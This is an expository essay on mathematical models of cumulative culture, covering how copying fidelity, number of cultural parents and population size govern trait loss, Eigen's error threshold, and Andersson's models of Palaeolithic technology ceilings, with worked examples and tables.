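# Copying Fidelity, Population Size and the Accumulation of Technology in Models of Cumulative Culture

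## What cumulative culture is and what the models count

Cumulative culture is the build-up, over generations, of socially learned skills and technology beyond what any one individual could invent. It includes bows, ships and computers and, on most accounts, languages, institutions and bodies of knowledge such as physics. According to Derex's *Cumulative Culture* (2026), the comparative psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues introduced the term in 1993 to explain the gap between what humans and other animals pass on. Since about 2004, researchers have built mathematical models to study how this build-up depends on copying accuracy, the number of people who learn from one another, and the way new technology develops from old.

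The toolkit of the Central Inuit, foragers of the Canadian Arctic, is a good example of what the models have to explain. In *The cultural evolution of technology*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich describe what these small groups needed to survive a year. They wore caribou-skin clothing, which required curing hides and making needles and thread. They had no wood to burn, so they carved soapstone lamps and fuelled them with seal fat for light, heat and melting ice to drink. They hunted seals at their breathing holes with harpoons made of several pieces. Their bows had to be short because they lacked the right wood for long ones, and short bows bend sharply and tend to break. Wood withstands compression better than stretching, so the Inuit lashed a woven web of sinew to the side of the bow that stretches. Bowmakers in central Asia and western North America glued their sinew on, but the glues available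 in the Arctic probably would not have worked in the damp cold.

Sir John Franklin's British expedition of 1845 spent two ice-bound winters in the same region, the second on King William Island, where Inuit have lived for at least 700 years. The area is rich in game, but everyone on the expedition died of starvation and scurvy. Boyd and colleagues treat this as an unplanned experiment, because the explorers had the same brains as the Inuit and two years to work out how to live there, but failed. A single disaster is weak evidence, and a ship's company in trouble has problems besides ignorance, but Boyd and colleagues note that the same thing happened to many other stranded explorers, and they conclude that "People don't invent complex tools, populations do."

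Social learning alone can't explain human cumulative culture, because many other animals also learn socially. Boyd and Richerson (1996) observed that rats, pigeons, chimpanzees and octopuses learn from each other, but that most of what they learn this way is behaviour that individuals can and do learn on their own. *Human cumulative culture* (Dean, Vale and colleagues, 2013) reviews the field evidence, which includes 39 chimpanzee behaviour patterns, such as nut-cracking and a hand-clasp style of grooming, that fieldworkers judged to be cultural. Tennie, Call and Tomasello argue in *Ratcheting up the ratchet* that chimpanzee traditions all fall within a "zone of latent solutions", meaning behaviours within reach of the species' existing mental abilities.

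Cultural designs differ from those produced by natural selection partly in how fast they change. Boyd and colleagues report that Charles Perreault compared 573 cases from the archaeological record with measurements from fossils. He found that the dimensions of pots, points and houses changed about fifty times faster per generation than those of jaws, teeth and thigh bones. Complexity does not distinguish cultural designs, because natural selection can also produce complex ones, such as the elaborate hanging nests that weaver birds knot without any social learning.

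The claim that only humans have cumulative culture is probably too strong. New Caledonian crows in some regions make stepped tools that look like an advance on plainer ones, though Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, object that a single bird might have invented the stepped version without building on earlier tools. Homing pigeons are a stronger case. Their routes improve over successive generations, and *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* notes that researchers have often taken this to meet all the core criteria for at least a basic type of cumulative culture. But no other species has anything like the sustained build-up behind the Inuit bow.

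### The ratchet

Tomasello's explanation uses the metaphor of a ratchet, a toothed wheel with a catch that lets it turn forward but not back. In Dean and colleagues' account of the idea, accurate social learning acts as the catch. When someone improves a tool, others copy it accurately enough that the improvement outlives its inventor, and the next person to modify the tool starts from the improved version. After enough rounds, the tool is too complex for any one person to have invented. Tomasello argued that only humans copy accurately enough for this, through imitation, language and teaching, and that other species keep losing their improvements and starting again.

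Improvements clearly must persist if anyone is to build on them, but there is less evidence that accurate copying is what makes them persist, or that its absence is what holds other animals back. Lewis and Laland remark that nobody had measured how faithfully different kinds of social learning transmit information, or how species compare. Boyd and colleagues list the accuracy of cultural learning outside the laboratory among the field's unsolved problems. Derex cites experiments in which people improved simple tools without copying the steps of manufacture, because they could work out how to make them from the finished object. The same is true of a pot of a certain shape, but presumably not of a sinew-backed bow.

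### Traits, copying and loss

The models usually count cultural traits. A cultural trait is one learnable item, such as a tool, a technique or a piece of knowledge, that a person or a group either has or lacks. Suppose a boy tries to learn to make a sinew-backed bow from his father and two uncles. These three men are his cultural parents, and n is the number of cultural parents, so n = 3. Transmission fidelity, p, is the probability that an attempt to learn a trait from one cultural parent succeeds. If the boy has a 60% chance of picking up the skill from any one of the men, p = 0.6. Some models instead use "fidelity" to mean how closely the copy matches the original. Better communication raises fidelity in either sense; *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* mentions language, teaching and breaking a task into simpler steps.

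Population size, N, is the number of people who learn from one another. It can be much smaller than the number of people alive if groups seldom meet.

A trait is lost when it disappears from the whole population, typically because the last person who knew it died without a successful pupil. The loss rate, λ, is how often this happens. If a boy never manages to make a decent bow but his cousins do, his failure doesn't count as a loss, because the group still has bow-making. A population can therefore copy traits quite poorly and still have a low loss rate, provided that enough people try to learn them.

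Lewis and Laland separate three ways to gain a trait. Novel invention produces a trait from scratch, called a seed trait. Modification alters an existing trait. For example, in the 18th century North American blacksmiths gradually gave the European trade axe a heavier, flattened back end, which made it swing more accurately and let it double as a hammer. Boyd and colleagues estimate that this small change took a century or more to arise and spread. Combination joins two traits. The hinged rudder on the stern of a ship seems to have come from joining the fixed side rudder of Norse trading ships to the iron hinges of castle and cathedral doors. The older traits can remain after a modification or a combination, so either can add one to the total.

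### Gains against losses

Let x be the number of traits a population holds. Suppose it gains γ new traits a year, however many it has already, and that each existing trait has the same small chance λ of disappearing in any year. Then the rate of change is

dx/dt = γ − λx

The gain stays fixed while the total loss grows with x, since a population with more traits has more to lose. Growth stops when the two are equal, at

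x = γ/λ

If a population gains 2 traits a year and loses 1% of its stock a year, the stock settles at 2/0.01 = 200 traits, where losses match gains, however many traits it had before. With 100 traits it loses only 1 a year, so the stock grows, and with 300 it loses 3, so the stock shrinks. Halving the loss rate to 0.5% raises the balance to 2/0.005 = 400 traits.

If a trait has a 1% chance of disappearing each year, it lasts 100 years on average, so a population that gains 2 traits a year ends up with about 200. Halving the loss rate doubles the average lifetime and therefore the stock, to 400. Doubling the rate of gain to 4 a year would also give 400, but the stock grows toward that level at quite different speeds in the two cases. With γ traits gained per year and a yearly loss rate of λ per trait, a population that starts with none has x = (γ/λ)(1 − e^(−λt)) traits after t years, which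 gives the following values.

| Years from zero | 2 gained a year, 1% lost | 2 gained a year, 0.5% lost | 4 gained a year, 1% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 79 | 88 | 157 |
| 100 | 126 | 157 | 253 |
| 200 | 173 | 253 | 346 |
| 400 | 196 | 346 | 393 |
| In the long run | 200 | 400 | 400 |

Better retention makes little difference in the first fifty years, because there is little yet to lose, but it has a larger effect later. A comparison of two societies, or two laboratory groups, over a short period can therefore miss the effect of retention.

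The plateau does not seem to depend on writing the equation for the population as a whole, because it also appears in *Evolving genealogies in cultural evolution* (2025), which models individuals. Each person invents traits at a constant rate, learners pick up everything their role model knows, and nobody forgets anything before death. Traits still disappear when their last carriers die, and the number in the population still settles at a steady level. In quite different work, *Phase synchronization between culture and climate forcing* uses the same loss term, −λ times the stock of culture, but replaces the constant gain with random innovations that are stronger where the population is denser.

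Without loss, the number of inventions does not plateau. In *Game-Changing Innovations*, a model of toolkits, the expected number of large inventions after t time steps is P × N × t, where N is the population size and P is the chance that one person makes such an invention in one step. With 2,000 people and a chance of one in a thousand a year, the population gains 2 inventions a year, as in the example above. After 400 years it has 800 and is still gaining 2 a year, whereas the population that loses 1% of its inventions each year has 196.

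Enquist, Ghirlanda and colleagues (2008), in *Why does human culture increase exponentially?*, point to counts of poems, musical works and scientific discoveries that rose exponentially. A constant γ produces at most linear growth, even with λ at zero. For growth to be exponential, gains must increase with the amount of culture already there, which requires a different equation.

### Three quantities that go by one name

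The equation counts traits, while other models in this literature track other quantities. Papers on all of these models use the terms "cumulative culture" or "cultural complexity".

Some models follow a single trait that is either present or absent, and measure how long it survives. Others follow how good people are at a single skill. The best known is the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's 2004 model, which he used to explain why Tasmanians lost complex tools. As Mesoudi (2011) describes it in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, every person has a skill level z. Each newcomer tries to copy the most skilled member of the previous generation, and most fall short but a few do better. The model gives the change in average skill from one generation to the next. Other models count how many traits a population holds, as the equation does, or how many each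 person holds, which can be far fewer.

A result about how long traits survive applies to the number of traits only if traits come and go independently. In that case, the number of traits is the rate of gain times the average lifetime, so anything that lengthens lifetimes raises the number in proportion. This calculation fails if traits depend on one another. In Mesoudi's example, nobody can learn algebra without arithmetic, so a population that lost arithmetic would soon lose algebra too, however long algebra would otherwise have lasted.

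Skill and the number of traits are even more loosely connected. When z falls in Henrich's model, people still make bows, but the bows get worse, so the number of traits stays the same. Conversely, a group that learns to recognise fifty more edible plants gains fifty traits, though each may be something one person could have discovered alone. Dean and colleagues call this mere accumulation and reserve "cumulative culture" for traits that become more complex or efficient through repeated transmission. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) does not require improvement, only that people modify traits and retain the changes, so its definition includes useless and even harmful traditions.

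Mesoudi also objects to the single number z because technology advances in discrete steps, each building on a particular earlier one. James Watt, for example, added a separate condenser to an existing steam engine rather than raising a general level of engine skill. Lewis and Laland deal with this problem by recording the number of traits and each trait's usefulness and complexity. They define complexity as the number of seed traits in a trait plus the number of modifications, so a tool made from two seed traits and altered three times scores five. When a paper reports that higher fidelity or a larger population "increases cumulative culture", readers first need to know which of these quantities went up.

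These models were designed for people, who die and copy one another imperfectly. An AI system's knowledge is stored in computer files, including its weights (the numbers that encode what it learned in training), and computers can copy files without error. If λ falls nearly to zero for this kind of knowledge, the ceiling at γ/λ becomes very high, and the question is what still limits how fast new knowledge arrives.

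## How many chances to copy keep a single skill alive

The loss rate depends on how people learn. *One cultural parent makes no culture* (Enquist, Strimling and colleagues, 2010) shows this by following one trait through the generations. In its model, x is the share of people who have the trait, not the number of traits.

### One cultural parent

Suppose every learner has one cultural parent, picked at random from the generation before. The learner needs a parent who has the trait, which has probability x, and the attempt to learn it must succeed, which has probability p. The share in the next generation is therefore px, and after t generations it is

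x_t = x_0 p^t

If everyone can make a sinew-backed bow and p = 0.9, 90% of the next generation can make one, 81% of the generation after that, and about 10% after 22 generations. With p = 0.6, the share falls below 10% within five generations. For any p below 1, the share falls toward zero, because each failure leaves the next generation with one fewer possible teacher and lost teachers are never replaced.

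Trying again with the same parent only slows the decline, because a boy whose only cultural parent can't make bows won't learn to make them however often he tries. At p = 0.6, at least one of three attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936, so the share of people who can make bows takes about 35 generations to fall to 10%.

A useful trait might survive because people who have it live longer and can teach for longer. If they live a times as long as other people, the share becomes

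x_{t+1} = apx_t / (apx_t + 1 − px_t)

The trait now persists if ap is greater than 1. At p = 0.9, it must lengthen survival by more than 11% to persist, and by 111% to hold a 90% share. If 90% of potential parents have the trait, 81% of learners acquire it and 19% don't. When learners with the trait live 2.11 times as long, their weight is 0.81 × 2.11 = 1.71, against 0.19 for those without it, so the trait's share stays at 90%. Enquist and colleagues consider benefits of this size extremely unlikely. They also think p = 0.9 is generous. Birdsong is among the most accurately copied animal traditions, and young birds learn it from several tutors on many occasions, yet its error rate is 15–25% per generation.

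People who fail to learn the trait might also discover it for themselves. If each of them does so with probability d, the share is

x_{t+1} = px_t + (1 − px_t)d

If p = 0.9 and 90% of the population has the trait, 81% of the next generation learn it from their parent. To keep the share at 90%, another 9% of the population must find it alone. They come from the 19% who didn't learn it, so d must be 9/19, or about 47%. But nearly half the population would then have the trait without any copying. For a harder trait, with d = 1%, the share settles at about 9%. That is nine times the share without copying, but most people still lack the trait.

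Some bottlenose dolphins in Shark Bay, Western Australia, forage with sponges, a habit that daughters apparently learn from their mothers. Kopps and Sherwin (2012), in *Modelling the emergence and stability of a vertically transmitted cultural trait*, simulated the population and found that sponging could last without any fitness benefit only if daughters learned it with virtually 100% fidelity. With a benefit of 5%, a fidelity of 96.25% was enough, and with a benefit of 10%, 92% was enough. The condition ap > 1 gives minimum benefits of 3.9% and 8.7% for the same fidelities, so it comes close to the results of a much more detailed model. Learning from one mother can therefore keep a skill alive if copying is nearly perfect, though Kopps and Sherwin inferred that fidelity from what the simulation needed rather than measuring it in dolphins.

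Some human crafts also seem to pass from father to son or mother to daughter, including arrowhead-making, glass-working, pottery and weaving. Enquist and colleagues reply that few researchers have measured who learned from whom. In one study of the Maya, 64% of sons learned to hunt from their fathers, but 13% learned from other relatives and 23% from people outside the family. Enquist and colleagues accept that a long apprenticeship may bring p close to 1. At p = 0.99, a skill with one teacher per learner takes 69 generations to lose half its practitioners, or about 1,700 years if a generation is 25 years. The skill is still not mathematically stable, but it may well be obsolete by then.

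### Two or more cultural parents

Now let each learner make n attempts, each with a different randomly chosen parent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − px, and all n fail with probability (1 − px)^n, so

x_{t+1} = 1 − (1 − px_t)^n

For n = 2 the right-hand side is 2px − p²x². Setting this equal to x and dividing by x gives the share at which the trait settles:

x = (2p − 1)/p²

With p = 0.6 this is 0.2/0.36, or 56%. With p = 0.5 it is zero, and the trait also dies out at any lower p.

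In general, a skill persists only if pn is greater than 1. When the skill is rare, each person who has it is a cultural parent to n learners on average and passes it on to pn of them, so the number of practitioners grows if pn is above 1. As the skill spreads, more lessons go to learners who have already picked it up from someone else. Growth slows and eventually stops, at the same share of the population for any starting share above zero. With n = 2 and p = 0.6, a skill that begins with 1% of people reaches 24% after 20 generations and 48% after 30, and levels off at 56%.

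The equation also gives the fidelity needed for a particular share.

| Cultural parents per learner | p must exceed | p for a 50% share | p for a 90% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

With a father and two uncles as cultural parents and p = 0.6, about 90% of boys will become bowmakers. With ten cultural parents, p = 0.23 is enough for the same result, although more than three-quarters of attempts to learn from a skilled teacher fail.

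A skill survives better when the attempts to copy it involve different people. If everyone starts with the skill and p = 0.6, 84% of the next generation has it whether each child makes two attempts with one parent or one attempt with each of two parents. After ten generations, the share is 17% with one parent and 58% with two, because a child with two parents can still learn the skill from one if the other never learned it.

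Having more parents also makes people more likely to share the same version of a trait. Enquist and colleagues simulated 100 people for 300 generations, with six equally easy variants of a trait, such as six ways to open a nut. When learners had one parent and rediscovery made up for the losses, no variant became the custom, because people who rediscovered the trait were equally likely to find any of the six. With several parents, one variant could spread by luck until most people used it. The biggest change came between one parent and two, even when the total number of attempts was fixed at ten per learner.

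The equation assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, which is probably too optimistic. Suppose p is 0.6 because 60% of boys have the dexterity to make a bow and always learn from a competent teacher, while the other 40% never learn. With three teachers each, the share of boys who can make a bow settles at 54% instead of the 90% the equation predicts, and no number of extra teachers could raise it above 60%. The threshold is still pn = 1, because a boy with the dexterity gains from meeting more teachers while the skill is rare.

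Learners may also choose whom to copy. Suppose having the trait doubles a person's chance of being successful, and each learner makes one attempt with one successful person. At p = 0.9, the share of people with the trait settles at 80%, so a single cultural parent can be enough. But the learner has to look at several people to find a successful one, and Enquist and colleagues found that learning from many people at random usually works better. With ten attempts at p = 0.5, the trait would have to make success more than 512 times as likely for spending all ten on one successful person to work better than spreading them across people chosen at random.

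Observations of animals mostly fit the idea that having several individuals to copy helps. Guppies are more likely to adopt a behaviour when more fish demonstrate it. Marsh tit mothers sing almost exclusively in the period just after fledging, when the young learn, and their song is virtually identical to the father's. Lind and Lindenfors (2010), in *The Number of Cultural Traits Is Correlated with Female Group Size*, found that chimpanzee communities with more females had more recorded cultural traits, but found no such correlation for males. Females use tools more and spend more time with the young, so they are more likely to be the cultural parents. They also move between communities and may bring traits with them, so the correlation could reflect the arrival of new traits as well as better retention of existing ones.

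The regent honeyeater, a critically endangered Australian songbird, is a clearer case of learners running short of models. Fathers don't sing while raising their young, and they later chase them away, so young males have to learn from other adult males. By the late 2010s only 200–400 birds remained, spread over 300,000 square kilometres. Crates, Langmore and colleagues (2021) found in *Loss of vocal culture and fitness costs in a critically endangered songbird* that 27% of wild males sang something other than the normal song of their region. Twelve percent of males sang only another species' song, and these birds lived where other males were especially scarce.

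Zoo-bred honeyeaters had lost the wild song completely, because the colony began with nestlings and the young learned from one another. *Rescue of the traditional song culture of a critically endangered songbird* (Appleby, Langmore and colleagues, 2026) describes how the zoos brought it back using two males from the wild. One tutor housed with 13 young males taught none of them the song. Groups of four or five, with one or two tutors, learned it so well that their songs were statistically indistinguishable from wild ones, and some pupils became tutors. Recordings alone failed to teach the song, even in small groups. After three years, 42% of the zoo males sang it.

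The models treat p as the same however many pupils a teacher has, but the tutor with 13 pupils seemed overwhelmed. That tutor also arrived late, when the oldest birds had already spent two and a half months without a tutor, so the effect of having many pupils can't be separated from the effect of the delay. The full song has effectively disappeared from the wild, where males now sing a version with half as many syllables.

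### Chance in small populations

A trait with pn above 1 lasts forever in an infinite population, but in a finite one the number of people who have it fluctuates and eventually reaches zero. The trait is most likely to be lost at the start, when few people have it. Suppose one person in a population of 100 invents a new knot, and each of 100 learners picks two cultural parents at random. Even if copying is perfect (p = 1), there is about a 13% chance that nobody picks the inventor, since 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13. If p = 0.6, the chance that nobody learns the knot is about 30%.

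An invention that survives the first generation may still disappear in the next few. In a large population with two parents per learner, the chance of early loss is about 69% at p = 0.6 and still about 20% at p = 1. Enquist and colleagues point out that the model predicts that most useful inventions never spread, a pattern that had puzzled animal researchers. They also suggest that chance could explain why chimpanzee communities in similar environments have different traditions.

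Once a trait is common, it can last a very long time. Enquist and colleagues calculated expected lifetimes for populations of 30, 50 and 100 people with two cultural parents each. As p increased from 0.4 to 0.65, lifetimes rose steeply, most of all in the population of 100. Around the threshold, a small improvement in copying changed traits from short-lived to "virtually immortal". This result explains why slightly better copying should preserve improvements for so much longer, a step missing from Tomasello's ratchet argument. Lewis and Laland later used the link between fidelity and lifetime to justify varying the loss rate in their simulation.

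Wakano, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving genealogies in cultural evolution, the descendant process*, give a formula that puts numbers on a similar effect. In their model people die at random moments and a newborn who knows nothing replaces each of them. Throughout life, people learn from randomly chosen others, and every lesson succeeds. Let k be the average number of lessons per lifetime. A trait that has become established lasts, on average, about

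T = [k/(k − 1)²] × √(2π/N) × e^(N(ln k + 1/k − 1))

generations, where one generation is an average lifetime. The formula applies when k is above 1, and k does the same job here as pn in the earlier model.

| Lessons per lifetime (k) | Lifetime of a trait with N = 100 | Lifetime with N = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 85 generations | 1,400 generations |
| 1.4 | 350 generations | 40,000 generations |
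| 1.5 | 2,000 generations | 2 million generations |

Population size appears in the exponent, so doubling it multiplies the lifetime many times over. This effect differs from Henrich's critical population size, which concerns average skill. The enormous figures in the right-hand column shouldn't be taken literally, because they hold only if conditions stay the same for all that time and no war or epidemic removes many practitioners at once.

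### Losing everything at once

The main model of Wakano and colleagues follows many traits at once, and learners pick up everything their role models know. In simulations with 100 people and 1.3 lessons per lifetime, the number of traits rose steadily for a while, collapsed to almost nothing and then began to rise again. The collapses happened even though population size stayed constant and copying was always accurate. There were about 83 of these cycles in 10,000 generations.

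The collapses happen because people copy many traits at once. A novice can learn nearly everything a knowledgeable person knows in one lesson, so at any moment most people know either nearly nothing or nearly everything. With 1.3 lessons per lifetime, the knowledgeable group averages 1 − 1/1.3 = 23% of the population, or 23 people out of 100. The group's members change constantly as some die and others learn. Occasionally, too many die before enough novices have learned from them, the group shrinks to zero, and all the old knowledge is lost.

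Over a long period, this model still agrees with the balance of gains against losses. Each person invents 0.1 traits per lifetime, so the population invents 10 per generation, of which about 77% vanish early and 2.3 become established. Established traits last 85 generations on average, so the population should hold about 200 traits, averaged over many cycles. An observer might find 20 or 600, depending on how long ago the last collapse happened, and could easily mistake the difference for one in copying ability or inventiveness.

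Archaeologists often attribute the sudden loss of a complex technology to a fall in population or to groups losing contact with each other. In this model, such a loss can also happen by chance. Wakano and colleagues compare it to traditional crafts, in which apprentices learn a whole cluster of techniques together and the cluster disappears if the last masters die without successors. However, they chose the assumptions for mathematical convenience, and their example of 100 people with only 1.3 lessons per lifetime is close to the threshold. By the same formula, 200 people with 1.5 lessons per lifetime would go about 2 million generations between collapses. Chance is therefore a plausible explanation for losses in small groups of specialists, but a poor one in large, well-connected populations.

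Wakano and colleagues also tried a version in which learners copy each of the role model's traits with 93% probability, and raised the number of lessons to 1.4 to compensate. The extra lessons made the chains of teachers and pupils last longer. But the number of traits no longer kept pace with the length of the chains, because each trait could be lost at any lesson and the oldest traits had been through the most lessons.

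## How copying errors cap the amount of knowledge a group can hold

Someone who learns nine traits out of ten can usually still use the nine, but a mistake in one step of a craft can ruin the whole product. A bowmaker who picks the right wood and shapes it well but lashes on the sinew badly may end up with a broken bow. If a craft has 20 steps that all have to be right, and a pupil has a 95% chance of learning each one, the chance of learning them all is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. With 100 steps it falls to 0.6%. Copying errors that hardly matter for a simple skill can therefore prevent people from passing on a complicated one. The theory of this limit comes from research on the origin of life.

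### Eigen's error threshold

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen asked how much genetic information the earliest life could have preserved. Its genes were probably strands of RNA, a close chemical relative of DNA, and they had to copy themselves without the enzymes that keep errors rare in modern cells.

Suppose a strand is L units long and copying gets each unit wrong with probability u. The whole copy is then correct with probability (1 − u)^L. Suppose also that an intact strand makes σ copies in the time a faulty one makes a single copy. Intact strands can hold their own against faulty ones only if

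σ(1 − u)^L > 1

This is the condition ap > 1 for a trait learned from one cultural parent, with σ in place of a and (1 − u)^L in place of p. Solving it for L gives the longest message that selection can keep intact:

L < ln σ / −ln(1 − u) ≈ ln σ / u

For σ = 10, ln σ is about 2.3, so the longest message is about 230 units with an error rate of 1% per unit and about 2,300 units with 0.1%. The error threshold is the error rate at which the condition fails for a message of a given length.

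If errors are never reversed, the share of intact strands settles at (σ(1 − u)^L − 1)/(σ − 1). The following values are for σ = 10 and u = 1%.

| Length in units | Chance of a perfect copy | Intact share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 56% |
| 100 | 37% | 30% |
| 150 | 22% | 13% |
| 200 | 13% | 4% |
| 230 | 9.9% | 0 |

Below the limit, selection removes enough faulty strands to keep most of the population close to the original. Beyond it, errors build up faster than selection removes them. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) models strands of 5 to 100 units with the same ten-to-one advantage. The change at the limit is sharpest in the long strands, and beyond it the population no longer carries any information about the fittest type.

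Raising the strength of selection, σ, from 10 to 100 only doubles the maximum length, to about 460 units, whereas cutting the error rate tenfold makes it ten times as long.

The formula assumes that one version works and that every error is equally bad. Many real errors do no harm, and *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution* argues that the threshold should therefore apply to what an RNA molecule does rather than to its exact sequence. If half of all errors were harmless, the effective error rate would halve and the limit would double. When several different sequences work well, the sharp threshold may become a gradual decline, according to *Bifurcations and Phase Transitions in the Origins of Life* (2025).

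Even so, the limit was a serious problem for theories of early life. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* calls even a 1% error rate optimistic, and says it would limit strands to about 100 units, enough to code for a protein of only 33 amino acids. Early life needed enzymes to copy its genes more accurately, but the genes for those enzymes were too long to maintain without more accurate copying. Biologists call this Eigen's paradox. One proposed solution, which *Dynamics and stability in prebiotic information integration* describes as the "bootstrap" approach, is that gene length and copying accuracy increased together in small steps.

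### Stone tools under a ceiling

Claes Andersson thinks copying errors also limited early human technology. In *Paleolithic Punctuations and Equilibria* (Andersson, 2011), he tries to explain why stone tools, which go back about 2.5 million years, changed for most of that time without getting much more complex, and why the advances came in short bursts. The bursts don't line up well with changes in anatomy. People with modern bodies lived for roughly 150,000 years before rich toolkits became widespread. Sophisticated tools also appear early at some sites and then disappear.

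Andersson argues that the toolmakers invented plenty but couldn't preserve what they invented, whereas the usual explanation is that they weren't clever enough to invent anything better. His model covers only knowledge that passes through personal contact, such as how hard to strike a stone and at what angle. Each step in the model lasts about 150 years, long enough that nobody alive at the start is alive at the end. A string of digits represents a group's knowledge, and each digit is copied correctly with probability q = 1 − u, where u is the probability of an error.

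He then removes every other obstacle. Each new digit is an improvement, and longer strings always bring a larger advantage. The strings still stop growing, at a length of

L = −1/ln q

which is about 20 for q = 0.95, 100 for q = 0.99 and 1,000 for q = 0.999. If the benefit of a string is proportional to its length, the number of intact copies it leaves is proportional to L × q^L. At q = 0.95 this comes to 6.0 for 10 digits, 7.2 for 20 and 5.1 for 40. Past about 20 digits, the extra risk of error outweighs the extra benefit. If every tool became ten times as useful, all three figures would be ten times as large and the best length would still be about 20.

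More inventiveness doesn't raise the ceiling either. In Andersson's simulations, the rate at which new digits appeared did not affect the final length of the strings, as long as it was above zero. But each time he raised q by 0.05, the strings quickly grew to a new plateau, a pattern much like the long stasis and sudden bursts in the archaeological record. People under such a ceiling could keep inventing things that their descendants would lose and invent again, and each generation might believe it was making progress.

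Better copying would have raised the limit on how much a group could know, but Andersson argues that it was hard to evolve for that purpose. Careful teaching takes time and attention now, while the technology it makes possible may take many generations to appear. In his preliminary simulations, selection quickly raised copying fidelity when higher fidelity carried no penalty. With even a very small penalty, fidelity fell to its minimum, despite strong selection for better tools. This is a cultural version of Eigen's paradox, because accurate copying had to develop while copying was still poor. He proposes that language, patient teaching and respect for tradition must first have been useful in other ways, for example in social life. Once a complex technology depended on them, its benefits could maintain them.

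Groups could also do more with the limited knowledge they can hold. A toolmaker who has the concept of a surface can remember "make a flat face" instead of a long list of blows. Many different tools can start from the same prepared piece of stone, so their makers can share the early steps. A group could also specialise. If it lived mainly on large fish, it could keep the skill of making elaborate spears and let other skills go. Specialising might explain why advanced tools sometimes appear in one place and then disappear.

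The archaeological evidence that copying errors limited technology is indirect. Tools that appear early and then vanish suggest that inventiveness wasn't the only limit, but a tool can also disappear because the group using it dies out or no longer needs it. Nobody has measured copying fidelity, q, for the Palaeolithic, and Andersson increases it manually in the simulation. A model in which intelligence rose in steps could produce the same bursts of technological change.

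### How far the analogy holds

Unlike a miscopied RNA strand, a pupil whose bow breaks can tell that something went wrong, then ask again, watch someone else or experiment. Such correction can greatly raise the ceiling. Suppose a pupil with one teacher misses each step of a craft 20% of the time. With three teachers who all know the whole craft, and independent failures, that rate falls to 0.8%. By Andersson's formula, the ceiling rises from between 4 and 5 steps to about 124. In a later model by Andersson, giving each learner several teachers had much the same effect as raising q.

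A finished tool also provides a partial check on copying errors. Andersson suggests that groups may have kept old tools as models, or half-finished ones to show the order of the steps. But some knowledge of a craft is tacit, meaning that neither master nor apprentice could put it into words.

People tend to reshape what they half remember into something familiar or easy to do, so their copying errors aren't random in the way mutations are. Some anthropologists describe this as a pull toward "cultural attractors", and it could keep a tradition stable even when copying is inaccurate. But in the simulation in *The Relationship between the Accuracy of Cultural Transmission and the Strength of Cultural Attractors*, copying that was too inaccurate could cancel out the effect of even a strong attractor.

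Andersson can reply that q already includes all this correction, because it measures what is left after 150 years of people checking and helping one another. That seems right, but it makes the theory hard to test, because the obvious way to estimate q over 150 years is to see which techniques lasted, which is what q is supposed to explain.

The analogy is weakest when applied to a group's whole body of knowledge as if it were one message. If someone gets the recipe for glue wrong, the group can still catch fish. The formula applies best to a single craft whose parts depend on one another, so a group with many separate crafts can hold far more knowledge than the ceiling for one.

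A copying mistake does not always destroy a whole craft, and *Fidelity and the Emergence of Stable and Cumulative Sociotechnical Systems* (Andersson, 2013) shows how much depends on whether it does. Its model follows one skill in a group of about 100 people. A pupil who gets any part wrong learns nothing, so the chance of learning the skill is q, the chance of copying one part correctly, raised to the power of the skill's complexity. Learners prefer teachers with more complex versions of the skill.

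In this model, a group can overshoot the ceiling because nobody can tell where it is. About 37% of learners succeed at the ceiling. A complicated version that only a few can learn may still attract the most pupils, so competition pushes the group past the point where gains make up for losses. The number of competent teachers then shrinks until it falls to zero by chance and the skill disappears. Higher fidelity doesn't prevent these crashes, because the group climbs to the new ceiling and then past it. A stronger preference for complex versions makes crashes more frequent.

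Andersson changed the model so that 5% of failed attempts produced a simpler but working version of the skill. Only this small change was needed to make a group of 100 stable, even when the preference for complexity was very strong, though groups of ten needed a much higher percentage. People who learned the simpler versions served as a reserve of teachers. Many human apprenticeships also start with easy tasks and build up, so an apprentice who never masters the craft can still do something useful and teach it. Andersson's conclusion that teaching matters for stability as well as accuracy is plausible, but it rests on the simulation rather than on a comparison of real crafts.

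### Population size under the ceiling

In Andersson's models, population size mainly affects how often a skill crashes, whereas Henrich's 2004 model makes it decisive for how complex a skill can become. Andersson and Törnberg (2016), in *Fidelity and the Speed of the Treadmill*, joined the two. Each learner picks a role model, with some preference for skilled ones, and ends up with a version of the skill whose complexity depends partly on luck. On average it falls short of the role model's complexity, a, by

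q^(−a) − 1

At q = 0.95, the shortfall is 0.7 for a complexity of 10, 1.8 for 20 and 6.8 for 40. Individual results vary around the average with a standard deviation of 1. A learner can therefore match the role model with some luck at a complexity of 20, but at 40 a match is so unlikely that no human population is large enough to count on one.

A larger group produces more lucky learners, but the shortfall from copying errors grows faster and faster as the skill becomes more complex. A simplified model, in which everyone copies the best person and all learners have the same q, gives a rough estimate of the highest complexity a group can sustain.

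| People | Highest complexity at q = 0.95 | Highest complexity at q = 0.975 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 37 |
| 100 | 24 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 28 | 57 |
| 10,000 | 31 | 62 |

Halving the error rate does more for a group of ten than making the group a thousand times larger.

Andersson and Törnberg found the same pattern in the full simulation. Population size mattered a good deal up to about 10 or 20 people and much less after that. When they cut a population from 5,120 to 20 in stages, average complexity fell only from about 21 to about 17. When learners had little preference for skilled role models, extra people only smoothed out the fluctuations. *Behavioral Modernity and the Cultural Transmission of Structured Information* (2014) uses a quite different model, in which traits have prerequisites, and reports much the same results with 100, 225 and 400 people.

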